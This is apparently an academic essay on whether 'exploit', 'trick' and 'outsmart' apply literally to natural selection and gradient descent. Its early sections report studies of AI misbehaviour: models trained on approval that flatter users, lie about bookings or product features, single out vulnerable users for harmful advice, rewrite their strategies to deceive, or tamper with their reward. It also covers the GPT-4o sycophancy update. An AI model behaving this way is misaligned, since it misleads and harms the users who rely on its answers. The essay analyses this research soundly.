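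Being rare does little to protect susceptible users, as the arithmetic of a single update shows. Suppose the susceptible 2% of users give encouragement 0.3 more approval than sensible advice, and everybody else gives it 0.1 less. If one parameter governed the advice to all users, it would drift towards sensible advice, since the average difference is 0.02 × 0.3 − 0.98 × 0.1, or −0.092. With a separate parameter for each kind of user, the one for susceptible users has a slope of 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.0015, when p is 0.5. This slope is positive, so the rarity of these users slows the drift towards encouragement but doesn't stop it. Treating the two kinds of user differently requires only some cue that tells them apart, such as the character descriptions in this experiment.

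Williams and colleagues also tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of travelling. No real people took part, so the study shows how training on exploitable feedback can change a model but not how common such feedback is.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), by Liang, Hu and colleagues, reports a larger effect in models trained to satisfy shoppers immediately. In each of its 3,600 scenarios, a simulated customer asks for a feature, and the assistant has private information about whether the cheapest item has it. When that information was inconclusive, a version of Llama-3-8b claimed 20.9% of the time before the training that the item had the feature, and 84.5% of the time after it. When the information showed that the item lacked the feature, the rate of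 such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions and treated the probabilities it gave to the options as its beliefs. The model's claims had changed much more than these probabilities. The researchers conclude that the model was no longer committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. The probabilities are a weak measure of belief, but they suggest that the information was still available in the model and no longer controlled what it said.

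Shapira and colleagues add that sycophancy usually starts in the reward. In their analysis, training can amplify a preference for agreement only if the reward already contains it, and that preference comes from the people who compared answers. Rewards that favoured agreement were common in their computational experiments, and the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. They also derive a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing.

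Models can also become more deceptive by revising their own strategies. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), by Ying, Dai and colleagues, language models compete for contracts, read the record of a bidding session, work out what went wrong and rewrite their own instructions, with no change to their weights. When permitted to deceive, one model raised its share of wins from 12% to 56% in this way while making more false claims. The model revising the strategy could represent the client and the rival, so the "evolving" in the title is quite unlike the blind processes of natural selection and gradient descent.

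### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update that OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI initially thought that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody was testing specifically for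 sycophancy before release. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This is one company's explanation of its own mistake, and it includes no measurements that separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. If the explanation is right, though, the case fills a gap in the experiments, because real users' reactions shaped the model and the same kind of people then received its flattery.

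### Three definitions of AI deception

Researchers who call such models deceptive usually try to avoid saying that the models mean to deceive. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) adapt Searcy and Nowicki's definition of animal deception, which requires that the signaller benefit. They add that withholding a signal can also deceive. They count an outcome as a benefit if it serves the model's training objective, for example by increasing its reward, or if it serves the objective the model seems to pursue, judging by its behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

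This definition applies to the model but not to gradient descent, which gives no signals. After training, a user who believes a wrong answer doesn't affect any reward, so the model gains nothing by the first measure unless we count the reward it would have received. The second measure avoids this problem but requires us to know what the model is pursuing.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to accomplish some outcome other than saying what is true. They say a system can do this without literally having beliefs or goals, as long as the false beliefs it causes are part of a regular pattern and it is optimising for something other than truth.

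During training, the model meets one part of this definition by inducing false beliefs, and gradient descent meets the other by optimising. Together, the model and its training fit the definition well. Gradient descent alone does not, because it doesn't give anyone answers. The trained model alone fits if its behaviour can be explained as promoting some outcome, which Park and colleagues think is often possible. Their definition is also the broadest. They count a model as deceptive when it repeats a popular myth, such as that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis, because it is imitating text instead of pursuing accuracy. But the model repeats the myth because people often write it, not because it misleads readers.

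*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, a November 2025 survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues, sets out three conditions for deception. The receiver's action must bring the signaller an actual or potential gain. The action must be rational given what the receiver believes. And the receiver's belief must differ from the signaller's, even if the receiver's belief is true. As the survey says, this definition doesn't require intent, but its last condition still requires the signaller to believe something. That excludes gradient descent and any model that has no beliefs, as well as a model that shares its user's mistake.

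Chen and colleagues apply their definition more loosely than they state it. They treat a scoring program as a possible receiver, citing a game-playing program that collected points by driving a boat in circles. A scoring program has no beliefs that could be mistaken, so the game-playing program seems to have exploited a flaw without deceiving anyone. More usefully, they suggest telling deception from accidental error by whether the false signal becomes more likely when it is more useful, recurs in similar situations, and changes what receivers do.

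| Definition | A model whose misleading answers won approval | Gradient descent alone | A model that repeats a common myth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes, if reward counts as a benefit | No | No, unless the user's response benefits it |
| Park and colleagues | Yes | No, though it does the optimising | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Only if it has a belief that differs from the user's | No | Not if it believes the myth |

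None of these requires that the model behave as it does because the behaviour misleads people, although the survey's tests for accidental error come close. Birch's definition does require this, so it fits the GPT-4o case better than the programming experiment, where the misleading programs had not earned reward through any person's response.

### Whether the model seeks approval

Kenton and colleagues' two measures of benefit raise the question of whether a model trained on approval wants approval. Alex Turner, who works on AI safety, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people too readily assume it does. In the usual methods, reward is a number that the update rule uses after the model has acted, and the model may never receive it as an input. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Turner compares it to a chisel, which shapes the model without the model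 needing to want it. A model that has often won approval by agreeing with people may just have acquired a tendency to agree.

Turner's argument does not rule out a model that comes to seek reward. A model that knows how engineers train it could form the idea of a score, and training would strengthen that idea if acting on it earned more reward. Williams and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which models tampered with their own reward, though very rarely and after training designed to lead them there. The distinction between seeking approval and simply having a habit of agreeing makes no practical difference as long as agreeing wins approval, because the flattery is the same either way. But if a user says that she gives high marks only to people who contradict her, a model that seeks approval will start to argue, while one with a habit of agreeing will go on agreeing.

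The evidence doesn't settle which kind of model such training produces. When Williams and colleagues gave their trained model a private space to reason in, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and seldom gave an openly harmful motive. It often seemed willing to manipulate people for their own good. This fits Turner's account, since the training rewarded the model for positive feedback but its stated reasons were about something else. However, Williams and colleagues point out that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what actually produces its answer.

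Wen and colleagues tested a detector that had almost perfectly identified sabotage deliberately planted in another model's programs, but on their own misleading model it did little better than guessing. Perhaps nothing in that model marked its wrong programs as deceptive, or perhaps the detector measured the wrong thing. Liang and colleagues' shop assistant is a stronger candidate for something like lying, because it claimed features that were missing according to its own information. But a learned habit of saying yes would explain those claims about as well as a plan to deceive.

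### The algorithm, the model or the firm

Gradient descent uses the raters' weaknesses only as a river uses weak rock. It would move the model towards sound answers just as quickly if raters approved 70% of sound answers and 60% of wrong ones.

The model is a more plausible exploiter than gradient descent, because its answers draw out the approval. It is doubtful, though, that the model gains anything. Kenton and colleagues stipulate that reward is a benefit, but for most models reward determines how somebody will alter them, and being altered is not obviously good for a model. If an exploiter has to benefit, whether the model exploits people depends on whether it has interests, which these experiments did not test. In Birch's use of the word, it is enough to draw out a response that suits a different situation, so a model that wins approval for wrong answers qualifies. The model that singled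 out the susceptible 2% qualifies most clearly, because it treated people differently according to their weakness.

The firm that chooses the score can gain, and the people who run it can have beliefs and intentions. It deliberately uses people's judgements, but that doesn't settle whether it takes unfair advantage of them. The paid evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study lost little from their mistakes apart from some bonuses, and the people at risk from such a model would be those who later rely on its answers. With GPT-4o, the users who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings were largely the same people who received the flattery.

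OpenAI says that it did not want a flattering model, so on its own account it did not intend to exploit anyone. But a firm, unlike the algorithm, could still meet Ferguson's weaker condition if it ought to have believed that its gains wronged somebody. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, its testers had raised doubts, and it released the update because users liked it. That may amount to negligence, but it is a weaker case for exploitation, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days and mentions no gain in its account. A firm that saw the same evidence and kept the update because flattered customers came back more often would not have this defence.

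## Whether the verbs are literal or metaphorical

Most of the definitions so far come from philosophers and biologists, who can define words to suit their work. Ordinary speech is a different kind of evidence. If people are speaking literally when they say an optical illusion tricked them, then in everyday English something without a mind can trick somebody.

### Tests from ordinary speech

One test of whether a verb requires intent is whether "unintentionally" contradicts it. It contradicts "murder", because a driver who unintentionally kills a pedestrian hasn't murdered him. It fits easily with "exploit", since a taxpayer can unintentionally exploit a loophole by ticking the wrong box. "Trick" is more awkward, but people do say "I accidentally tricked the dog" when the ball sticks in their glove and the dog runs after nothing. A man who hides his spare key so cleverly that he can't find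 it has unintentionally outsmarted himself, though the idiom still implies that he was clever.

The taxpayer did intend some things, such as filing his return, so the test shows only that the subject need not intend the particular result. Something with no intentions at all might still be unable to exploit anything.

A second test is to try the verb with a lifeless subject. Minkoff's *Argument Structure and Animacy Entailment* gives "The wind stole the money" as a sentence that fails because "steal" requires an animate subject. "The illusion tricked me" and "the ice exploited a crack in the rock" sound fine, but "the lock outsmarted the burglar" sounds like a joke.

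A sentence can sound natural and still be a figure of speech. People who say that a car refuses to start will admit that it isn't really refusing. But someone who says that an illusion didn't really trick her seems to mean that she saw through it. This suggests that "trick" is literal here, in the loose sense in which fog deceives hikers.

The last test is whether the sentence still makes sense when "but nobody was doing it" is added. "The fog tricked the hikers, but nobody was tricking them" makes sense. "The wage system exploits the weavers, but nobody is exploiting them" makes sense to people who believe in structural exploitation, but sounds contradictory to people who think of exploitation as a wrong that one person does to another. "The chess program outsmarted me, but nobody was outsmarting me" is acceptable unless one credits the programmers with the win. The test is not much use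 for fireflies, because it is unclear whether a firefly counts as somebody.

### What the subject must be able to do

The linguists Folli and Harley noticed that we can say a groom ate a wedding cake or the sea ate away a beach, but not that the sea ate a beach. According to Chen (2025), in *Agents are anti-telic*, they argued in 2008 that the subject in such cases needs "teleological capability", meaning that its own qualities and abilities equip it for the event, whether or not it is alive or has a will. The sea can't eat a beach because it can't chew or swallow, though its waves can wear the beach away. In *Dispositional causation*, Copley similarly explains why some lifeless subjects are acceptable in terms of what can cause what, and counts both intentions and physical tendencies among the relevant dispositions.

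A drawing can make two equal lines look unequal, and a firefly can produce a false flash. Natural selection can only make a variant more or less common, which may be why "natural selection removed the pale moths" sounds literal and "natural selection tricked the male firefly" doesn't.

Chen complains that this notion of capability depends largely on intuition, because linguists have no formal tests for it. One of Chen's examples suggests a sharper test. A Mandarin speaker can say, word for word, that Xiaohong snapped a branch for a long time, meaning that she kept trying to snap it. The same sentence about the wind is unacceptable, although the wind can snap a branch in an instant. The English verb "try" provides a similar test. "The firefly tried to trick the male, but he flew off" sounds natural, while "the illusion tried to trick me" personifies the illusion. So the firefly seems closer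 to a human trickster than the illusion is, even if she doesn't literally try.

Freestone (2024), in *Evolution Isn't Teleological, Writing About it Is*, blames grammar more. He thinks that making something the subject of an active verb by itself suggests a deliberate agent. But nobody infers a motive from "the sea eats away the beach". His own examples also suggest that the topic matters more than the grammar. He expects readers to find more purpose in "natural selection finds the fittest organisms" than in "water finds the path of least resistance", though the two sentences have the same grammar.

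### Figdor's literalism

Current usage may not settle the matter, because science can change what people count as a literal use of a word. Figdor (2014), in *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, discusses research papers that describe neurons as preferring some inputs and fruit flies as making decisions. She argues that we should take these claims literally by default, and that the verbs refer to the same capacities as they do in people. In *1. The Problem*, a blog post about her later book, she draws a comparison with the periodic table, which led chemists to classify matter by objective criteria instead of by how it seemed to people. She thinks scientists are now doing the same for minds.

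In her first argument, Figdor contrasts "rotate" with "pirouette". Planets and dancers both literally rotate, but a planet can pirouette only metaphorically, because the word describes what ballet dancers do. If psychological verbs applied only to humans, she says, they should be specialised and infrequent, like "pirouette". She thinks the linguistic evidence shows that many of them are general, like "rotate".

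The same contrast counts against reading some uses of "outsmart" literally. "Outsmart" adds cleverness to "beat", much as "pirouette" adds ballet to "rotate". Bacteria that survive a drug literally beat it, as a planet literally rotates, but they don't literally outsmart it. "Trick" is harder to classify because, although the illusion certainly misleads people, it is unclear what "trick" adds to "mislead".

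Figdor's second argument is that scientists successfully apply the same mathematical models to humans and to other living things. One of her cases is the drift-diffusion model of decisions. Evidence for the better of two options builds up at an average rate v, with random noise, until the total reaches a or −a, and the animal then chooses. If the noise has a variance of one unit per second,

probability of choosing correctly = 1/(1 + e^(−2va))

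average time taken = (a/v) × tanh(va)

With a fixed at 1, the animal is right 98% of the time in an easy choice (v = 2) and takes 0.48 seconds on average. In a hard choice (v = 0.5), it is right 73% of the time and takes 0.92 seconds. People, and fruit flies choosing between two strengths of an odour, are also slower and make more mistakes when the options are hard to tell apart. Figdor infers that people and flies share a capacity, because that is a simpler explanation than two different capacities that fit the same model.

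This argument could prove too much. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that her patient has a disease. She runs a test that is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 30% of people without it. After a positive result, the chance is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%. Suppose also that 20% of the moths in a wood are dark, and that 90% of the dark moths and 30% of the pale ones survive the season. The same calculation gives the new share of dark moths, about 43%. If a shared model were enough for a verb to apply literally, the moth population would literally have drawn an inference about which colour was better.

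Figdor could answer that the quantities have to play the same role as well as fit the same formula. The doctor's 43% is how strongly she expects the disease, and it guides what she does next, while the moths' 43% is just the share of them that are dark. In the fly's brain, though, something apparently does build up and determine which way the fly goes. With that restriction, Figdor's argument supports using the verbs literally for some products of natural selection much better than for natural selection itself.

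In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, Figdor claims only that such sentences are literal, so they could still be false. On this view, somebody who seriously wrote in a journal that natural selection tricks male fireflies could be making a false literal claim rather than using a metaphor. Figdor sets aside popular writing, such as Dawkins's on selfish genes, where metaphor is common. She also says that the restriction to living things may be temporary, given advances in artificial intelligence.

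### The charge of nonsense

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued in 2003 that much of this language is nonsense, and so neither true nor false. Smortchkova, in *Pieces of Mind*, a review of Figdor's book, describes two parts of their case. They accuse neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy", the mistake of applying to a part what makes sense only of the whole. On their view, a person decides, and saying that her brain decides is like saying that a clock's spring tells the time. They also hold that human behaviour supplies the criteria for applying psychological words. We learn what "prefer" means from people who reach for one thing, push away another and complain when they get the wrong one. A neuron does none of this, so on their view nobody has yet explained what it would mean for a neuron to prefer something.

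Only the second part applies to natural selection and gradient descent, since neither is a part of a person. Natural selection doesn't reach for anything or look pleased when a male comes down. A chatbot is a harder case, because it can produce the words somebody would use to deceive a customer, and talking is a large part of human behaviour. Bennett and Hacker would presumably reply that words count as such behaviour only in the life of a creature that also acts and feels.

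Figdor answers that her critics treat past usage as if it fixed all future usage. "Neuron" comes from a Greek word for plant fibres, and nobody thinks brain scientists misuse it. She also denies that human behaviour is the primary criterion for applying psychological words, because successful models now provide another. She adds that an activity of a whole can also be an activity of its parts, as when a galaxy and the planets in it both rotate.

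Bennett and Hacker could answer the first point with their view that scientists may give an old word a new meaning, but must then say what it is and stop drawing conclusions that depend on the old one. A referee of Figdor's paper made the related objection that a person's preference for tea implies a lot about what she will choose and say, while "the neuron prefers this frequency" only redescribes how the neuron responds. Figdor thinks the referee assumes, but needs to show, that the human consequences are part of preferring rather than part of being human.

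She seems right that Bennett and Hacker can't rule out new uses in advance. But their demand for an explanation is reasonable, and easier to meet for some of the verbs than for others. Biologists can say exactly what they mean by calling a firefly deceptive. It is much less clear what someone would mean by calling natural selection clever, beyond that its results are good.

### Several senses, dead metaphors and indispensable ones

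*What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020), a commentary on Figdor, takes a position between these two. It argues that most such uses extend the words' existing senses, which may concern only behaviour. "The plant wants water" would then be literal but not refer to what a thirsty person feels.

Linguists distinguish a word with several related senses from a word with one sense that leaves something open. Rappaport Hovav and Levin (2024), in *Variable agentivity*, find both in the verb "sweep". It has one sense for sweeping with a broom, which requires an agent, and another that leaves open whether there is an agent, so the wind can sweep leaves across a yard.

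One way to test whether a verb has separate senses is to give it two subjects. "The fog and the con man both tricked him" sounds like a play on words, which suggests that "trick" has a loose sense for fog and a stricter one for people. "Anglerfish and con men both trick their victims with bait" sounds much less odd, so "trick" may have a sense that covers both and doesn't require intent. But this evidence is weak, because someone who imagines the fish as cunning would accept the sentence too.

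Figdor discusses a view of this kind in *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, and objects to the common assumption that a verb applied to nonhumans describes an inferior version of the real thing. A mantis shrimp's vision differs from ours, but nobody concludes that it sees only in a weaker sense. *Pieces of Mind*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, replies that she overlooks the possibility that two capacities can be similar, different and equally genuine. A firefly's trickery might resemble a swindler's without being the same capacity or a poor copy of it.

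The verbs may also have begun as metaphors that have since died. "Electric current" is a dead metaphor, since people use it without thinking of water. Suárez Pascal argues in *Merging Biological Metaphors* that "selection" is still a live one, because biologists who agree about the mechanisms and the mathematics still disagree about whether selection is creative or merely removes the unfit. "Exploit" seems closer to dead, since a geologist who writes that water exploits a fault in the rock is unlikely to be thinking of a person.

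The philosopher Richard Boyd described metaphors that a theory can't yet do without. Comparing an atom to the solar system helps students, but physicists can state atomic theory without it. When psychologists began to describe thinking as computation, they had no literal description to use instead. Boyd thought such a metaphor could still refer to something real, much as a name can, while researchers are still working out what that thing is.

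Few uses of the three verbs need this defence, because most are easy to paraphrase. "Natural selection exploits the frog's hearing" means that calls with chucks spread because females already responded to such sounds. "Natural selection outsmarted the doctor" means that resistant bacteria survived a treatment she expected to work. "Deception" in biology is a better candidate, because biologists keep using the word while philosophers still argue about what counts as deception. But the deceiver there is an organism, such as a firefly, rather than natural selection.

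### Darwin and Wallace on "natural selection"

Darwin answered similar complaints about his term "natural selection". In the third edition of the *Origin of Species*, in 1861, he admitted that the term was false if taken literally. But he argued that nobody objected when chemists spoke of the elective affinities of the elements, although an acid does not strictly elect the base it combines with. He added that people speak of gravity as ruling the planets, and that everybody knows what such expressions mean.

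Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, objected to the term. In a letter of 2 July 1866, published by the Darwin Correspondence Project, he urged Darwin to adopt Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" and warned against personifying nature too much, a fault he admitted sharing. In an extract printed in Darwin's published letters, he called Spencer's phrase "the plain expression of the fact" and Darwin's metaphorical and to some extent incorrect. He thought that even a personified nature does less to select special variations than to exterminate the worst ones. The Project reports that he had crossed out "natural selection" wherever it occurred in his own copy of the *Origin* and written in Spencer's phrase.

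In his reply of 5 July, Darwin agreed about the merits of Spencer's phrase but raised "a great objection", that it can't serve as a noun governing a verb. One can write that natural selection preserves a variation, but hardly that survival of the fittest preserves it. Darwin also still saw some advantage in linking natural selection to the work of breeders. He found the phrase's grammatical limit inconvenient, but it would have prevented some of the sentences at issue here, since nobody would write that survival of the fittest tricks male fireflies.

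*From ends to causes (and back again) by metaphor*, by Blancke, Schellens and colleagues, describes a notebook entry from September 1838 in which Darwin compared the struggle for life to a hundred thousand wedges, forcing well-adapted forms into gaps and pushing weaker ones out. Over the following months he adopted the comparison with breeding, and many of his readers later mistook natural selection for an agent with aims. He might have avoided this problem by keeping the earlier image, since wedges don't choose anything.

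In an 1868 passage that the Project quotes, Darwin conceded that the term natural selection "seems to imply conscious choice", but he expected readers to disregard this after a little familiarity. He was right that a literal account was available, as one eventually was for chemical affinity. But the comparison with chemistry is weaker support for his prediction about readers, because acids and bases don't produce anything that looks designed. Freestone found no similar complaints about writers who personify particles, including one who described an electron as finding the proton "terribly attractive".

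Proposed replacements for "natural selection" can also imply intent. *Does teleology hang on in Venice?* (2010), a blog post, argues that purposive language suits only purposive systems. One of its readers suggested "natural winnowing", but winnowing is also something farmers do on purpose. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg prefers "environmental filtration", which is better because filtering can happen without an agent, as when sand filters water.

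### The three verbs compared

The table lists one process and one product for each verb. The last three columns give the verdict under three theories of meaning, assuming each sentence is a serious claim in a research paper.

| Sentence | Ordinary usage | Can the subject do it? | Figdor's literalism | Bennett and Hacker's criteria | Several senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection exploits the frog's hearing | Acceptable, like ice and rock | Only as ice can | Literal, and true in a thin sense | Acceptable if the verb isn't psychological | Literal in the thin sense |
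| The male frog exploits the female's hearing | Acceptable | Yes | Literal and true | Acceptable on the same condition | Literal |
| Natural selection tricks the male firefly | Odd | No | Literal but false | Nonsense | Metaphor |
| The predatory firefly tricks him | Acceptable | Yes | Literal, and true if function is enough | Doubtful, since she behaves little like a person | Literal in a sense that leaves intent open |
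| Gradient descent outsmarts the raters | Odd | No | Literal but false | Nonsense | Metaphor |
| A trained chess network outsmarts its opponent | Acceptable | Yes, if it searches ahead | Literal, and probably true | Probably nonsense | Literal in a sense that doesn't require understanding |

None of these theories makes it literally true that natural selection tricks anybody or that gradient descent outsmarts anybody. They disagree only about whether such a sentence is false, figurative or meaningless. For the firefly and the chess network, however, they disagree about whether the sentence is true. Better experiments might not end that disagreement. If one model of signalling explained swindlers and fireflies equally well, Figdor would have a good reason to say that they share a capacity. Bennett and Hacker could accept every result and still say that whether to call what fireflies do "tricking"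 is a question about the rules for using the word.

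## Whether the vocabulary misleads people

"Natural selection tricks the male firefly" may be harmless even if it is false, since a reader who knows some biology will take it as a remark about fireflies. It does harm if readers then expect natural selection to behave like a trickster. People who exploit, trick or outsmart others tend to plan ahead, try something else when stopped, and act for somebody's benefit, and we can blame them for it. None of this is true of a blind process, and readers who think it is will make wrong predictions.

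### Four false conclusions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of the bacteria in a hospital resist a drug, and that without the drug resistant cells leave 10% fewer descendants per generation than other cells. Evolution has no foresight, so when the hospital stops using the drug, the bacteria don't stay resistant in case it comes back. The ratio of resistant cells to other cells shrinks by a tenth each generation. Resistant cells make up about 34% of the population after 50 generations and 0.3% after 100, and the drug will work again for a while. Real bacteria sometimes stay resistant for longer, but only because resistance barely reduces their reproduction or a later mutation has removed the disadvantage.

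A human opponent who is blocked looks for another way to get what he wants. The earlier calculation gave roughly a one-in-a-million chance that any bacteria would survive two drugs at once, but someone who thinks of bacteria as such an opponent will expect them to get round both about as surely as they got round one. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, the models misled people much less often. An engineer who thinks of training as an opponent might still think it pointless to repair a flawed score, expecting training to find another way to trick the raters.

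Sometimes a new trick does appear. When Williams and colleagues removed harmful conversations from their training data, their assistant began talking users out of travelling, which presumably still won approval. To predict whether this will happen again, one has to look at what the new score rewards, and imagining that training is determined to deceive doesn't help.

Readers who hear that evolution exploits the frog's hearing may mistakenly think the species benefits, because an exploiter usually gains something. Among elephant seals, a few males father most of the pups and many father none. A planner who cared about the species would produce far more females than males, because the extra males eat without adding pups. Yet elephant seals have about as many sons as daughters because, as Fisher reasoned, parents of sons would have more grandchildren if males were scarce. *Undergraduate Biology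 Students' Teleological and Essentialist Misconceptions* lists related beliefs, such as that plants give off oxygen because animals need it and that evolution strives towards higher forms of life.

People who blame a process usually expect things to improve once they get rid of it. Suppose a firm blames gradient descent for its model's persuasive wrong answers and switches to a method without gradients. In each round, the firm keeps only the answers that raters approved, then has the model give sound and wrong answers in the same proportions as the kept answers in the next round. With the earlier approval rates of 70% for wrong answers and 60% for sound ones, the ratio of wrong to sound answers rises by a sixth each round. A model that began with equal numbers gives wrong answers 82% of the time after ten rounds. The fault lay in the raters' approval and the firm's decision to rely on it,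 and the new method didn't change either one.

Werth and Allchin (2020) argue in *Teleology's long shadow* that people's habit of seeing purpose in nature encourages them to project human norms onto it. Someone who thinks that fireflies cheat in the human sense has made this mistake, even if he predicts their behaviour perfectly.

### The leaning towards purpose

People might draw these conclusions whatever words biologists and engineers used. Psychologists have found that adults readily accept purpose-based explanations, even for things that have no purpose.

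Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *The human function compunction*, asked adults to judge purpose explanations, for example that the sun gives off heat because warmth nurtures life. Some had to answer very quickly, some fairly quickly, and some could take their time. Those who had to hurry accepted more of these explanations. They made no more mistakes than the others about control statements, for example that hills form because floodwater freezes, so haste had not simply made them careless. One interpretation is that purpose explanations seem right at first and people reject them only on reflection.

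Physical scientists should be a hard test of that idea, because they explicitly reject such explanations in their work. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2012) gave scientists the same kind of task and hurried some of them, allowing about three seconds per statement. One statement was that bats hunt mosquitoes in order to control over-population. The hurried scientists accepted more unwarranted purpose statements than the unhurried ones did. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that a follow-up study found the same pattern among academics in the humanities. These academics accepted fewer of the statements than college students did, and no more than the scientists. Long education seems to reduce the tendency, but scientific education seems to reduce it no more than other kinds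 do.

It is less clear what people mean when they accept these statements. ojalehto, Waxman and Medin (2013), in *Teleological reasoning about nature*, doubt that the statements express a belief in design. Infants can already tell natural things from artefacts, and it would be strange for schoolchildren to lose that ability. Indigenous people without a Western scientific education are often experts on their local plants and animals, which would also be strange if everyone needed such an education to overcome a mistaken belief in design. They suggest that purpose statements can instead express how living things are related to one another. Somebody who agrees with the statement about bats may only mean that bats keep mosquito numbers down, and a "true" or "false" answer doesn't distinguish this from a belief in design.

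None of these experiments compared one way of describing evolution with another. They suggest that many readers will readily accept a purpose if a writer's verbs imply one, but also that some would think of a purpose anyway, so better wording may help less than one would hope.

### What changes with the wording

Legare, Lane and Evans (2013), in *Anthropomorphizing Science*, tested whether wording causes the error by varying it in stories for 88 children aged 5 to 12. The stories were about animals that changed over time. One kind referred to what the animals needed to survive, another to what they wanted, and the third explained the change by natural selection. The stories about wants were the least likely to lead children to a scientifically accurate interpretation. The stories about needs helped about as much as those about natural selection.

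This suggests that the damage comes from mentioning desires, not from every word that hints at a purpose. Some critics of purpose language are much stricter. Freestone reports that the plant scientist David Hanke criticised Richard Dawkins merely for writing that certain cells "need" to preserve the whole genome. The results with children suggest that "need" is fairly harmless.

The experiment did not test sentences like "evolution exploits the frog's hearing". In its stories the animals wanted something, whereas in that sentence the apparent agent is evolution. The researchers also compared the stories only with one another, so the result shows which kind helped children least, but not whether stories about wants left them more confused than no story would have. Adults who know the theory may be harder to mislead, although the hurried scientists are a reason not to count on it.

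Students hear a lot of this language. Betz and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Construal-Consistent Instructor Language in the Undergraduate Biology Classroom*, studied transcripts of 90 classes, five from each of 18 courses at two American universities. They checked each minute of biology teaching for language that fits one of three intuitive ways of thinking: in human terms, in terms of purposes, or in terms of hidden essences. One lecturer said that an inhibitor "tricks the cell into thinking that there's an energy crisis". All 90 classes contained such language, which appeared on average in 43% of the minutes at one university and 60% at the other. Lecturers personified things at least as often in advanced courses as in courses for non-specialists.

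Those percentages overstate how often lecturers talk about agents, because the researchers also counted examples that merely involve people, such as runners whose muscles build up lactic acid, and generalisations such as "all plants contain chloroplasts". They didn't test any students, and they point out that you can't tell from a lecturer's words how students interpret them.

Betz and colleagues do cite earlier studies in which students who used this kind of language in written answers were more likely to agree with misconceptions. But a student who already thinks that bacteria try to become resistant will naturally write that they try, so the misconception may cause the wording. It is also unclear which kind of wording matters. In *All about Humans?*, a conference poster on students and faculty, Nielson, Pitt and Coley (2022) found that only human-centred language, and not language about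 purposes, was significantly related to misconceptions. In this research, "human-centred" language can include using people as examples as well as treating cells like people.

The evidence that wording causes the error therefore comes mainly from one experiment on children. *Darwin's tales*, a study of how children's books present evolution, says that thinking of living things in human terms often leads to the idea that organisms consciously decide to evolve. That fits the experiment, but a study of books can't show what their readers believe. None of this research concerned machine learning. Researchers could easily test the effect on engineers by telling some that training tricked the raters, telling others that raters had approved wrong answers, and asking both groups what would happen if the firm changed the score.

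### Agent talk as a source of hypotheses

Biologists who defend agent talk say it helps them think of things to test. Much of the evidence for this is their own testimony, but they can also point to predictions that came true.

Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour helps animals survive and reproduce, routinely ask what an animal should do if it wanted as many offspring as possible. Male yellow dung flies wait for females at fresh cow pats. The longer a male mates with one female, the more of her eggs he fertilises, but the later he can start looking for the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding and guarding each female takes 160 minutes, and that he fertilises 60% of her eggs if he mates for 20 minutes, 85% if he mates for 40 and all of them if he mates for 100. He then fertilises 20%, 25.5% or 23% of a female's eggs per hour of his time, so 40 minutes is the best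 of the three. In the 1970s, the biologist Geoff Parker did this kind of calculation with measurements from real flies. He predicted that they would mate for 41 minutes, and they mated for about 36.

The gene's-eye view treats genes as if they were trying to get copies of themselves into later generations. It makes a surprising prediction about ants. Male ants develop from unfertilised eggs, and as a result a worker is three times as closely related to her full sisters as to her brothers. In 1976 Robert Trivers and Hope Hare asked what each party in the nest would want. The queen is equally related to her sons and daughters, so she would want the colony to put equal resources into young males and young queens. The workers would want three times as much to go to young queens. (They would want no more than that, because if males were any scarcer, each male's extra mates would outweigh the workers'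 closer relationship to their sisters.)

Other biologists disputed Trivers and Hare's data, but the theory also implies that workers have less reason to favour their sisters when the queen has mated with several males, because many of those sisters are only half-sisters. In 1994 Liselotte Sundström reported that in one species of wood ant, colonies whose queen had mated once produced mostly females, while colonies whose queen had mated several times produced mostly males.

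These results are good evidence for the theories, but it is harder to say how much agent talk contributed. Parker's calculation finds the highest value of a rate and doesn't refer to what the fly wants. W. D. Hamilton published the mathematics of kinship in 1964. He credited genes with intelligence and free choice in 1972, as a temporary device to make an argument more vivid. The ants are a better case for agent talk. If workers and queens are described as wanting things, it is natural to ask whether they want the same thing, and a biologist who thought only about gene frequencies might have taken longer to ask.

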